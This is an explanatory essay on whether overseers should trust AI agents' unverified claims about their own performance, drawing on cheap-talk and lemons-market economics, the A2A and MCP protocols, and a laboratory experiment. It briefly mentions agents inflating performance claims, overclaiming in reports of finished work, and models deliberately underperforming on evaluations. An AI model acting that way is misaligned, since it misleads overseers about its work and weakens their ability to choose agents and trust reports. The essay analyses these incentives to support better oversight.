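# Should overseers rely on AI agents' unverified claims about their own performance?

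## What does an overseer know when agents describe their own performance?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching for information, writing and running code, or calling other programs. People and companies give agents tasks, and agents pass parts of those tasks to other agents. The overseer is the person or AI system that chooses which agent gets a task, often from several that offer the same service, and bears the result. Economists call the overseer a principal or delegator. A performance claim is an agent's statement about its ability, its past results or its chance of success on the task at hand.

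The overseer sees only what agents claim about their abilities. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) models this by giving each agent *i* an advertised capability *aᵢ*, which the overseer observes, and a true reliability *rᵢ*, which it never observes. Reliability is the probability that the agent's result on some class of task is correct. It can also vary with the input (a contract reviewer may do well on short contracts and badly on long ones), so even an honest single figure is an average over tasks that may be very different from the overseer's own.

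In a hypothetical case, three agents offer to review a company's code. They charge the same price and raise equally few false alarms, and each states what share of the bugs it finds.

| Agent | Claims to find | Truly finds | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| B | 88% | 85% | 3 points |
| C | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

Inflation is the amount by which a claim exceeds the agent's true performance. An overseer who hires the agent with the highest claim gets A, the worst of the three, because the agents inflated their claims by different amounts. Subtracting ten points from every claim would still leave A with the highest. If all three had added ten points, the highest claim would have come from the best agent, but the overseer can't tell from the three claims who added 35 points and who added two.

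A need not be lying. Its figure might be true of easier code, or A might be wrong about its own performance. Mittal treats confident wrong answers as the typical fault of agent networks and regards them as sincere mistakes. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) likewise think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations, and they expect this to change once agents act for different owners with unknown objectives. The cause matters less when the overseer is choosing an agent, because the 95% figure looks the same whether or not A is lying.

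Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, nobody can check it and it binds nobody. A's claim of 95% is cheap talk in this example. In the standard theory, such claims carry no information when every agent wants the job regardless of its ability. A's claim would no longer be cheap talk if A's owner had to refund the fee for every missed bug.

### What kind of task, and what kind of claim

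*Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, is a framework for handing work to agents. It treats delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, which also transfers authority and responsibility and needs some mechanism for trust between the parties. An AI agent with a task can do it alone, or give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, an agent with which it has established trust, or an agent it doesn't know. The last case is the main one in which an overseer has little to go on except the agent's own claims about its performance.

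The framework describes tasks by eleven traits, a few of which determine how much depends on an agent's claim being true. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to validate the outcome. When the outcome is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof, the overseer can delegate without trusting the agent. Open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or a lot of expensive oversight. Criticality and reversibility determine how much harm a bad choice does and whether it can be undone. For example, an agent can redo a poor draft of an email, but it can't restore a database that it has deleted. Code review is only partly verifiable, because the overseer can confirm each bug that the agent reports but can't easily confirm that there are no others.

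Verifying a performance claim means establishing whether it is true from evidence that the agent doesn't control. How an overseer can do this depends on what the agent has claimed.

To check a claim of general ability, such as "I find 95% of bugs", an overseer needs test tasks that resemble its own and whose answers it already knows. If the agent reviews code, for example, an engineer could plant bugs and count how many the agent finds. The result holds for the version tested, but Mittal points out that a provider can silently replace the model while leaving its advertisement unchanged.

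Overseers need outside evidence even for claims about a past record ("I reviewed 400 changes last quarter and missed twelve bugs"), which look firmer because they concern events that have already happened. To check such a claim, the overseer needs a log that someone other than the agent kept, with the failures included, and some assurance that the agent now applying is the one that did the work. Someone must also have discovered the misses, because a reviewer whose customers never recheck its work will have no misses on record.

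An agent may also state its confidence on the task at hand, for example "I am 90% sure that I can fix this." A single outcome can hardly refute such a statement, since an agent that is right to say 90% still fails one time in ten, so the overseer needs to compare many statements with their outcomes. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A calibrated agent succeeds on about nine in ten of the tasks for which it says 90%. (Tomašev and colleagues also use the term "trust calibration" to mean that the overseer's trust matches the agent's true capabilities. An overseer can achieve this even with a badly calibrated agent, by ignoring what it says.) Calibration is also different from skill. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and says "60%" before every task is perfectly calibrated. Its statements would help an overseer choose between agents, but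 they would be useless for deciding which tasks to give this agent.

An agent's report of finished work comes after the choice and might say, "I read all forty files, ran the tests and found every bug." A log can show whether the agent read the files and ran the tests, but not whether it found every bug, because an agent can open all forty files and still miss most of the bugs in them. If the agent's own record of actions contradicts its report, the report is an overclaim. These reports influence the overseer's next choice, since they are often all the overseer learns about how the last one went. They also accumulate when agents delegate to other agents. Mittal calculates that a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time gives a correct final answer only about 61% of the time, even though each agent passes on a confident result.

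### What agents publish about themselves

Two open protocols set the format in which many agents and tools now describe themselves. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers one agent delegating work to another. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). More than 150 organisations supported it in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent's use of outside tools and data. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026).

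Under A2A, an agent's provider publishes an agent card, a short machine-readable file. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data types, lists the card's fields. The card gives the agent's name, a description, its provider and version, the addresses at which it accepts work, the login methods, the media types it takes and returns, and a list of skills. The "capabilities" field holds technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its responses. Each skill has an identifier, name, description and keywords, with optional example requests. The reference describes skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", but no field records the likelihood of success.

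The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a sample agent card for a fictional route planner, with a skill that "calculates the optimal driving route" based on traffic and road closures. The card's format has no field for how often the route is optimal or who measured this. A provider could write a percentage into the description, or define an extension to hold one, but the figure would still come from the provider. Ghumare observes that other agents read the skills list when they decide where to send work, and that its example requests are therefore closer to product copy than to documentation. A client also cannot inspect how the agent works, because A2A deliberately lets agents work together without sharing their plans, memory or tools. The remote agent also reports its own final task status, such as "completed".

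MCP is no more informative on this point. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, lists a name, a description and an input schema as the parts of a tool definition, along with an optional title, icons, output schema and annotations. The output schema lets a client check the format of an answer. If a weather tool must return the temperature as a number, 22.5 passes even if it is wrong. An error flag covers failed calls, invalid inputs and breaches of business rules, so the flag is normally false for a wrong answer in the right format.

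The annotations come closest to describing behaviour. They include four yes-or-no fields: whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. These fields concern side effects rather than success. Model Context Protocol (2026), on its own blog, describes all the annotations as hints with no guarantee of accuracy, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

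Mittal's table compares A2A cards, MCP tools and ordinary function calling. All three describe how to call the service, but none has a field for reliability, the conditions that lower it, the evidence behind a claim or the date the claim expires. The paper sketches what a clause-summarising agent might publish instead. The entry would give a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark of stated size and date, and would note that reliability is lower beyond roughly eight thousand tokens (word fragments) of text. It would apply to one version of the underlying model and be valid for thirty days. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new measurements, but the current specifications confirm its account of what the two protocols leave out.

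### What a signature on a card proves

A2A allows providers to sign their agent cards but doesn't require it. The provider first prepares the card by removing the signature field and certain default values, then putting the rest in a fixed order without extra spaces, so that the same content always yields the same bytes. The provider then signs the result with a private key. The client prepares the card in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, nobody has altered the card since the holder of the private key signed it.

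Signing an agent's card helps against an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where work is sent. A signature alone doesn't prove identity, because its header can contain the address of the public key. A client that simply fetches the key from there has tied the card to whoever controls that address, which may not be the company named on the card. A client can avoid this by taking keys from a store it already trusts. Even then, Ghumare stresses, it must decide separately whether it wants to delegate to the organisation behind the key.

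The signature proves nothing about the agent's ability. Agent A's owner can sign a card stating that the agent will find 95% of bugs, and the signature will verify even if the claim is false. An attestation, a separate document in which a third party signs a statement about the agent's measured performance, would bear on ability.

### Three things to compare it with

Whether an overseer should rely on agents' claims depends on what it could do without them. In the code-review example, choosing an agent at random finds (60 + 85 + 78) / 3, or about 74%, of the bugs on average, while choosing the agent with the highest claim finds 60%.

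The overseer could also do the work itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when delegating beats deciding alone if the overseer is unsure of the agent's accuracy and values. In one example, there are two equally likely states of the world and two bets, each of which wins 1 in its own state and loses 1 in the other. An overseer choosing alone expects to gain 0. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first state when it is true and 0.9 to the second when it is true, so it always picks the winning bet, and delegating is worth 1. The calculation depends on the overseer's beliefs about the agent's accuracy, which an unverified claim leaves unsettled.

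Handing over *every* possible decision requires a good deal more. For an agent that shares the overseer's aims, Herrmann and colleagues take from earlier work the condition of total trust: whenever the overseer learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, the overseer must come to expect at least *t* too. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \geq t] \geq t,$$

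where the expectation with the subscript π is the overseer's and the plain one is the agent's. Applied to agent A, this would mean expecting it to find at least 95% of the bugs. And the condition concerns what an agent expects, while a claim is only what it reports, so relying on the claim takes a further assumption of honesty. A single job asks for much less. An overseer who would find 70% of the bugs itself, and whose time costs as much as an agent's fee, need only judge whether an agent finds more than 70%. B's figure is three points too high, and it still puts B on the right side of that line, as C's does C. A's is on the wrong side.

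The overseer could instead pay for a test. Suppose the code contains 200 bugs and each missed bug costs $50. A perfect test would lead the overseer to choose B, which finds 170 bugs, while an agent picked at random finds about 149 on average. The test is then worth up to about $1,070 to an overseer who would otherwise pick at random. It is worth $500 to an overseer who could find 80% of the bugs unaided, plus whatever that overseer saves by not doing the review.

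Real tests can misrank agents, and more precise tests cost more money. With 100 planted bugs, each treated as an independent trial, A would almost never score highest, but C would outscore B about one time in ten. Separating B and C by two standard errors would take roughly 245 bugs. The larger test probably isn't worth the cost here, since choosing C instead of B loses only seven points, compared with twenty-five for choosing A.

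## Why does theory say that costless claims carry no information?

Unlike planting bugs, asking agents how good they are costs nothing. But a weak agent gains as much from being chosen as a strong one does. If some answer made an agent more likely to get the job, weak agents would give that answer too, and the overseer would learn nothing from it.

Zhang and Bayer (2022), in *Delegation based on cheap talk*, prove that costless claims carry no information for one overseer and two applicants. They used the proof as a benchmark for a laboratory experiment with people, but it applies to any applicant that wants the job and knows its own ability.

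### One overseer, two applicants

In their game, the overseer and both applicants each have an ability θ, which is the value of the result if that party does the task. The three abilities come independently from the same distribution, which runs from 0 to some maximum and has mean $\bar\theta$. Each party knows only its own. The applicants send their messages at the same time. The overseer then either does the task itself or gives it to one applicant and pays that applicant a fixed bonus *B*. The overseer's payoff is

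$$U_D = \begin{cases} \theta_i - B & \text{if applicant } i \text{ gets the task,} \\ \theta_D & \text{if the overseer keeps it,} \end{cases}$$

and applicant *i* receives *B* if chosen and 0 if not. The applicant's own ability doesn't appear in its payoff, and the whole result follows from that.

In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, and the overseer interprets each message based on which agents send it. So if half the weak agents call themselves strong, the overseer knows this and discounts the claim accordingly.

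Suppose a piece of code has 100 bugs and two agents apply to look for them. Each is equally likely to be strong, in which case it finds 90 bugs, or weak, in which case it finds 50. The overseer would find 55 bugs without an agent, and it values the fee for hiring one at ten bugs. If every agent were honest, the overseer would hire an agent that said "strong" (90 − 10 = 80, which is more than 55) but never one that said "weak" (50 − 10 = 40). A weak agent that told the truth would never get the job. If it said "strong" instead, it would get the job whenever its rival said "weak" and half the time when its rival also said "strong", or three times in four overall.

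So weak agents start to lie, and the word "strong" loses value as they do:

| Weak agents that say "strong" | Bugs the overseer expects after "strong" | Bugs it expects after "weak" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50 |
| A quarter | 82 | 50 |
| Half | 77 | 50 |
| All | 70 | Nobody says it |

Lying spreads to all the weak agents, because even when half of them lie, the other half would still do better by saying "strong". Once every agent says it, the overseer expects 70 bugs, the same as before it asked. It picks an agent at random and nets 60 bugs on average, five more than it would find alone. With honest agents it would have averaged about 74. An overseer that could find 65 bugs alone would do the job itself, although honest agents would have raised its average to 76.

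### The general proof

Zhang and Bayer prove the general case in two steps. In Proposition 1, they show that all the messages an applicant uses in equilibrium must give it the same chance of being chosen. An applicant's expected payoff is *B* times that chance, whatever its ability, so if message *a* gave a better chance than message *b*, no applicant would send *b*.

Proposition 2 states that these messages must also leave the overseer with the same estimate of the applicant's ability. Write $\mu_i$ for the overseer's estimate of applicant *i* after hearing its message. The overseer hires *i* when $\mu_i$ exceeds both its own ability plus the bonus and its estimate of the other applicant, so the chance of being chosen is

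$$p_i = \Pr(\mu_i > \theta_D + B)\cdot \Pr(\mu_i > \mu_{-i} \mid \mu_i > \theta_D + B),$$

where $\mu_{-i}$ is the estimate of the rival. The applicant doesn't know how good the overseer is. Even a slightly higher estimate would persuade some overseers that would otherwise have kept the task, so the first factor rises with $\mu_i$, and the second never falls. Two messages that produced different estimates would therefore give different chances, which Proposition 1 rules out. The estimates must also average out to the prior mean $\bar\theta$, because the overseer interprets messages correctly. If they are all equal, each of them is $\bar\theta$.

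The remaining cases are those in which every message gives the agent a chance of being hired of exactly one or exactly zero. A chance of one is impossible, since an overseer of the highest possible ability never gains by paying someone else. To exclude a chance of zero, Zhang and Bayer assume that mean ability is at least *B*, so that the least able overseer would be willing to delegate to an unknown applicant. The result depends on this assumption. If the fee in the example were worth 95 bugs, no overseer would hire even a strong agent. Agents would then have no reason to lie, and they could all describe themselves truthfully in equilibrium, but their descriptions wouldn't affect hiring.

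The proof covers claims in any form, so letting agents send percentages, ranges or pages of free text wouldn't help the overseer. Claims can still carry information that doesn't affect the average. For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to find 50, 70 or 90 bugs. Agents that find 50 or 90 might say "specialist", while those that find 70 say "generalist". The overseer's estimate is 70 after either word, so an overseer that cares only about the average can't use the words to choose between agents.

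Adding a second applicant doesn't keep the first one honest, because an applicant knows nothing about its rival beyond what the overseer already knows, so its message can't confirm or contradict the rival's claim. A second expert can help when both experts know the same facts. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) describes a result of Marco Battaglini's in which two biased experts both know about several aspects of a question. Each can credibly report on matters where it has no reason to mislead, and the decision-maker combines the two reports to work out the truth. Rival code reviewers that have never seen each other's work lack this shared knowledge. In the example, the better of two random agents finds 80 bugs on average, but the overseer still gets 70 because it can't tell which agent is better.

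### When the agent and the overseer partly want the same thing

The proof assumes that an agent wants the job however badly it would do it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender whose interests partly overlap with the receiver's. They find that the sender reveals only which of several intervals its information lies in. (Their theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a corrected one.)

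For instance, suppose an overseer decides what share of its code reviews to send to an agent. The agent's ability *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the overseer's ideal share is *t*. The agent's provider would like a little more, *t* + *b*, but not everything, perhaps because it must redo failed reviews for free. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the actual share and its ideal share.

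With *b* = 0.1, exact claims aren't credible. An agent with ability 0.5 would claim 0.6, the overseer would learn to subtract 0.1, and the agent would then claim more. But two broad claims can be credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The overseer assigns a share of the work equal to the midpoint of the claimed range, either 0.15 or 0.65. An agent with ability 0.25 wants a share of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully claims to be below 0.3.

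In this standard example, each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so high claims are vaguer than low ones. The two claims above remove about 63% of the variance in the overseer's estimate. With *b* = 0.05 the agent can credibly use three intervals, and with *b* = 0.01 it can use seven. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no claim is informative. A smaller *b* makes informative claims possible but does not guarantee them, because there is always another equilibrium in which the overseer ignores everything the agent says and the agent has no reason to say anything meaningful.

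*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory test of a related situation. A manager chose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four states of the world was true. In three states, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager earned most from project A (120, against 10 for the worker) and the worker earned most from project C (120, against 10 for the manager). When the manager asked for a message rather than delegating the choice, workers almost always told the truth in the three states where interests aligned and distorted it in the fourth.

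In the fourth state, the worker's best lie is to claim that it is the third, where C is best for both. The payoffs imply that a manager who expects this lie should still choose C after hearing "third state", provided that the conflict arises less than about 23% of the time. A message can therefore be worth following even if its sender occasionally has a motive to lie. In the hiring game, however, a weak agent always has such a motive.

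### When lying has a cost

Lying might also be costly in itself for an agent. With the overseer that finds 55 bugs, falsely saying "strong" raises a weak agent's chance of being hired from zero to between one half and three quarters, depending on how many other weak agents lie. If lying costs more than three quarters of the fee, all weak agents tell the truth and the overseer learns which agents are strong. If it costs less than half the fee, they all lie and the overseer learns nothing from their claims. In between, only some weak agents lie, so "strong" is partly informative.

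Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies the case where ability can take any value between 0 and 1 and bigger lies cost disproportionately more. The costs he has in mind are penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying. In the equilibria he studies, agents of low ability exaggerate by predictable amounts, so the overseer can infer their true ability. Agents of high ability cluster at the highest claim. They can't all be told apart because each agent would have to claim more than the agents of lower ability, and claims reach the top of the scale before every agent has a distinct one.

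His worked example again uses squared losses, and it can be solved for an agent that always wants the overseer to think as highly of it as possible (*b* = 1). The lying cost has weight *k*. At *k* = 1, a lie of a given size hurts the agent as much as an equal gap between the overseer's estimate and the estimate the agent wants.

| Weight of lying cost, *k* | Agents whose claims reveal their ability | Agents that all claim 100% |
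|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | All |
| 1 | Lowest 9% | Top 91% |
| 2 | Lowest 35% | Top 65% |
| 4 | Lowest 62% | Top 38% |

With *k* = 4, an agent that finds 50% of bugs claims to find about 74%, and the overseer correctly infers the true rate. If an honest newcomer with the same ability claimed 50%, the overseer would assume that it was exaggerating too and estimate that it finds only 28%. The overseer can rule out weak agents by their modest claims, but it can't tell the strongest agents apart, because every agent that finds more than 62% of bugs makes the same claim. Its estimate for all of them is 81%.

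This also explains why claims drift upwards, which cheap-talk theory alone doesn't. When agents can claim anything without penalty, a claim's meaning depends only on how they use it. All agents could say "50%" or pick numbers at random, and their claims would be as uninformative as if they all said "100%".

The pile-up at the top happens only when the scale has an upper limit. Kartik et al. (2007) showed that without a limit on ability, even a tiny disincentive to lie allows every agent to reveal its true ability, because a higher claim is always available. The percentage of bugs found cannot exceed 100, so that result does not apply to it.

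A gullible overseer can keep an agent's claims informative, as a cost of lying can. If the receiver might take a message literally, a sender that wants an estimate only slightly higher than it deserves has to avoid exaggerating too much. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think that a modest share of credulous managers helped keep messages informative in their experiment. But this works only if the sender and receiver partly share interests. An agent that always wants the highest possible estimate does best by telling a credulous overseer "100%", whatever its ability.

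### Comparative claims

By Proposition 1, every message must leave the agent equally well off, since otherwise it would send the better one. With a single ability, every message must therefore lead to the same estimate. With two abilities, different messages can lead to different estimates, because a message can raise the overseer's estimate of one ability and lower the estimate of the other.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that an informative equilibrium of this kind always exists when the sender knows about at least two things and the receiver knows exactly what the sender wants. Suppose an agent offers testing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Each ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and the provider profits equally from a higher estimate of either. If the agent says "I am better at testing than at refactoring",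 the overseer's estimate of its testing rises from ½ to ⅔ and the estimate of its refactoring falls from ½ to ⅓. The opposite statement swaps the two estimates. The provider profits equally from either statement, so the agent has no reason to lie about which ability is better.

Both sides can benefit. In one of their examples, a seller offers two products to a customer who might buy neither. Saying which product is better raises the chance of a sale from ½ to ⅔, and the customer gets a better product on average. An agent that offers two services could likewise say which one is better.

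Comparative claims can be informative even when the provider cares more about one skill than the other. Suppose the provider cares four times as much about the overseer's estimate of the agent's testing as about the estimate of its refactoring. "I am better at testing" is then no longer credible, because every agent would say it. But the agent can still use two messages with a different dividing line between them. One moves the overseer's estimates to about 0.44 for testing and 0.74 for refactoring, and the other moves them to 0.56 and 0.26. The provider values these two pairs equally. The overseer learns mostly about refactoring, where the provider has less reason to exaggerate.

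Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that with more skills and the same kind of weighted preferences, an agent can reveal almost everything except one dimension, the weighted total that the provider wants to raise. This is a serious gap for an overseer choosing between agents, since an agent that is bad at everything can make the same comparative statement as one that is good at everything. The statement also carries no information if the agent knows that the overseer only needs testing, because there is again only one relevant ability and every agent will claim to be better at testing.

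*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) gives a more general theory of this sort of *cheap talk*, covering senders whose preferences don't depend on what they know. If a way of revealing information guarantees the sender at least some payoff *s*, some messages may yield more than *s*, which would tempt the sender to overuse them. Making those messages less informative lowers their payoffs to *s*. The sender then has no reason to lie, because no message is better than another.

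The overseer's option of doing the job itself can distort the agent's comparisons, even when the agent otherwise shares its preferences. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent that recommends one of several projects but gives no weight to the value of the principal's alternative. When that alternative is moderately attractive, the agent leans towards projects that look good enough for the principal to accept, even if another project would be better for both.

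Costless statements can also help an overseer interpret other evidence. *Self-evaluations* (Silva, 2020) finds that they are useless for jobs with one relevant skill but can be useful when there are different ways of being good. In one example, a worker is worth 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the employer wants to reward workers worth more than 0.5. The worst worker scores well on an evaluation 50% of the time, the middle worker 10% and the best worker 90%. Rewarding everyone who scores well therefore misses most middle workers, and gains the employer about 0.057 per worker. The employer could instead let workers choose beforehand whether a good or a bad score earns the reward. The middle worker would choose the bad score and the best worker the good one, while the worst would have even odds either way. The employer's gain rises to about 0.083. The worker's statement is still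 costless, but it commits the worker to one interpretation of evidence that the worker doesn't control.

### How good agents leave the market

Zhang and Bayer's applicants can't leave, and their abilities are fixed. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), Akerlof (1970) considers what happens when sellers can withdraw. His main example is the used-car market, where sellers know more about the cars than buyers do. Mittal's paper on AI agents' advertised capabilities takes its title from Akerlof's.

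Agents A, B and C from the code-review example can show how the mechanism works. Suppose that each percentage point of bugs found is worth $1 to an overseer, and that better agents cost more to run:

| Agent | Truly finds | Worth to the overseer | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $60 | $45 |
| C | 78% | $78 | $70 |
| B | 85% | $85 | $80 |

All three agents are worth hiring, because each costs less to run than its work is worth. But overseers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value, about $74. B would lose money at that price, so it leaves. The average value of A and C is $69, which is less than C costs to run, so C leaves too. Only A, the worst of the three, is left. Together the three could have created $28 of value above their costs, and $13 of that is lost. Announcing their quality wouldn't help B and C, because A would make the same announcement.

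This unravelling happens only if quality is expensive. If B cost only $50 to run, it would stay in the market at a price of $74, although overseers still couldn't identify it.

Providers also have little reason to improve their agents. Imagine a hundred agents that each find 60% of bugs and could find 85% if their providers spent another $15 per review on extra checks. The improvement is worth $25 to an overseer. But if only one provider made it, the market average would rise by a quarter of a percentage point, which would raise the price by only 25 cents, so no provider would spend the $15. Likewise, if all the agents already found 85%, each provider could save $15 by dropping the checks and lose only 25 cents in price.

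### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The assumption about payment fits many AI agents well. A provider that charges per call earns the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, and it also writes the agent's card, so its claims there closely resemble those in Zhang and Bayer's game. The resemblance is weaker if the provider refunds failures or charges only for success, because it then gains less when a weak agent is chosen.

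If providers copy whatever descriptions win the most jobs, strong and weak agents will end up with similar descriptions, even if neither the providers nor the agents work out the equilibrium. The model's assumption about the overseer is more doubtful. An overseer that understood the incentives would ignore the claims and choose at random, but an AI overseer might take them literally and, as with agent A, do worse than random.

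The argument applies less clearly to what a model itself says about its current task, because the provider earns the fee and the model may have no tendency to seek work. Training could also make the model less likely to make false statements, somewhat like Kartik's lying cost, though it wouldn't stop the provider from writing a false card. However, the theory assumes that every applicant knows its own ability, and a model may overestimate its own.

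Two further assumptions may fail for AI agents. The game is played only once, but many agents deal with the same overseers repeatedly and could acquire reputations. The proof also assumes that the applicants' abilities are independent, but two agents built on the same model probably have similar strengths, so what one knows about itself is evidence about the other. The argument that a second applicant adds nothing therefore doesn't cover such agents, although ignoring both agents' claims is still an equilibrium.

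## Do people choose well among applicants whose claims they cannot check?

In theory, an overseer has no reason to listen to what applicants say about themselves when every applicant wants the job. Zhang and Bayer had 339 people, mostly university students, act out this situation for money in a laboratory in Adelaide. The applicants made far more honest claims than the theory predicts. The results show less clearly how well the overseers used those claims, partly because only about 35 of the 113 hired anyone.

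### The adding-up game

Participants first spent seven minutes adding sets of five two-digit numbers, for one Australian dollar per correct sum. They didn't know what would follow. A computer then put them into groups of three and made one member of each group the overseer. The other two could apply to work for the overseer, and each applicant sent one message about their first-round score.

The overseer could keep their own first-round earnings or swap them for what one of the applicants would earn in a second round, minus a $4 bonus for that applicant. An overseer with 8 correct sums who hired an applicant who then solved 16 would get $12 instead of $8. An overseer with 13 sums would lose $1 by hiring the same applicant. Participants solved 13 sums on average in the first round and 16 in the second.

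The design removes several complications. Applicants earned a dollar per sum in the second round whether or not anyone hired them, so those who got the job had no reason to slack off. Overseers knew exactly what they were giving up, because they had already done the work. Each group played only once, so nobody could learn from experience or build a reputation.

Zhang and Bayer varied the message space, which is the set of messages that an applicant may send:

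- In the Number treatment, applicants filled in a single figure for their correct answers.
- In the Interval treatment, they picked a range of four scores. The ranges depended on the overseer's own score, which always sat at the top of one. For an overseer with 16 sums, the ranges ran 13 to 16, 17 to 20, 21 to 24 and so on.
- In the Text treatment, they wrote whatever they liked in up to 400 characters.

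Overseers also saw a small avatar for each applicant. Before the first round, all participants had answered questions, on topics such as their role models and childhood dreams, that were meant to bring social identity to mind. They had then picked the avatar that best represented them from a set of eight, each showing a man or a woman with an Asian, Black, White or non-specific appearance. Each group contained one male and one female applicant.

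### How honest the claims were

Almost half of the applicants in the Number treatment reported their exact score, and most of the others added only a little. The rank correlation between claims and true scores was 0.818, on a scale where 1 means that the two put the applicants in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. It was 0.755 in the Interval treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If scores and claims followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.818 would mean that the higher of two claims came from the better applicant about four times in five. In the theoretical equilibrium, the higher claim would come from the better applicant half the time.

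Applicants who had to state a range were no more truthful than those who stated an exact figure. In the Interval treatment, 34 of 70 applicants claimed their true four-point band and 24 claimed the next one up. When Zhang and Bayer sorted the exact figures from the Number treatment into the same bands, 38 of 71 applicants had claimed their true band and 23 the next one up.

Weaker applicants lied more often and exaggerated more. The paper's estimates imply that an applicant with 5 correct sums had about a 70% chance of making an untrue claim, and one with 20 had about a 41% chance. On the fitted line for exact figures, a true score of 5 corresponds to a claim of about 9, and a true score of 20 to a claim of about 22. So the claims understate the gap between good and bad applicants but mostly preserve their order.

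The average applicant exaggerated their first-round score by two or three sums, and practice raised the average score by three in the second round. An overseer who misread the claims as predictions for the second round would therefore, by coincidence, have been about right on average.

Twenty of the 226 applicants declined to be considered. Some of the weaker ones explained that they would rather stay silent than lie, while a few strong ones declined because the bonus didn't make up for giving a large payoff to someone undeserving. In Kartik's model of lying costs, nearly every agent inflates its claim. The large share of exactly true claims here suggests that aversion to lying varies a lot between people, and that for many of them it outweighed the value of a better chance at four dollars.

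This fits the evidence from 90 experimental studies of how people report private information, which Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). According to Zhang and Bayer's summary, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical study, a participant rolls a die in private and receives more money for reporting a higher number. If each point were worth $1, honest people would average $3.50 and people who lied as much as possible would each get $6. People who gave up three-quarters of the difference would average about $4.10.

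Such studies usually have no rival and no overseer who is harmed by the lie, so they don't settle what happens when people compete for a job. They do make it unlikely that the honesty in Adelaide was peculiar to one group of students. However, they measure people's reluctance to lie, which AI agents may not share.

### How the overseers used them

To see whether claims influenced hiring, Zhang and Bayer counted the "profitable" ones, those that exceeded the overseer's own score by more than the bonus. They estimated how much these claims raised the chance that an overseer hired somebody. They also estimated how much sending the highest profitable claim raised an individual applicant's chance of being hired. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) in brackets.

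| | Number | Interval | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer hires somebody: one profitable claim rather than none | 0 (16) | +26 (15) | +68 (13) |
| Overseer hires somebody: two profitable claims rather than none | +24 (19) | +47 (19) | Too few cases |
| Applicant gets the job: sent the highest profitable claim | +21 (11) | +22 (10) | +76 (12) |

In the Number treatment, the paper finds no reliable effect of profitable claims on the decision to delegate. Overseers' opinions of their own performance did matter. For each additional 10% of participants they thought had beaten them, overseers were about six percentage points more likely to hire. Zhang and Bayer conclude that the exact figures contained information but that overseers failed to extract it, unlike overseers in the other two treatments.

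Their explanation is that exact figures make people think about lying. A range such as "21 to 24" makes the overseer wonder where in the range the true score lies, which may distract them from asking whether the range itself is true. The idea draws on earlier experiments with vague messages, but the Adelaide experiment didn't test it. The ranges also differed from the exact figures in being built around the overseer's own score, so that hiring was profitable whenever the applicant's true score was at least two ranges above the overseer's. Overseers who received exact figures had to work this out for themselves, and they may have had more trouble with that comparison than with deciding whether to trust the applicant.

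Free text gave overseers something else to judge, since applicants revealed themselves partly by the kind of message they chose to write. Many messages fell into more than one of these categories:

| Content of the message | Senders | Average true score | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact score | 31 | 13.8 | 35% |
| Mathematical ability or background | 25 | 11.8 | 28% |
| A promise of effort, performance or earnings | 24 | 14.2 | 25% |
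| Appeals to trust, "we", "help" | 20 | 14.1 | 15% |
| Unrelated babble | 11 | 9.5 | 0% |

The babblers had significantly lower scores than everyone else, and nobody hired them. The equilibrium proof implies that an applicant who wants the job would never send a message that is sure to fail. Yet these applicants asked to be considered and then wrote something irrelevant, apparently to avoid both admitting a poor score and lying about it.

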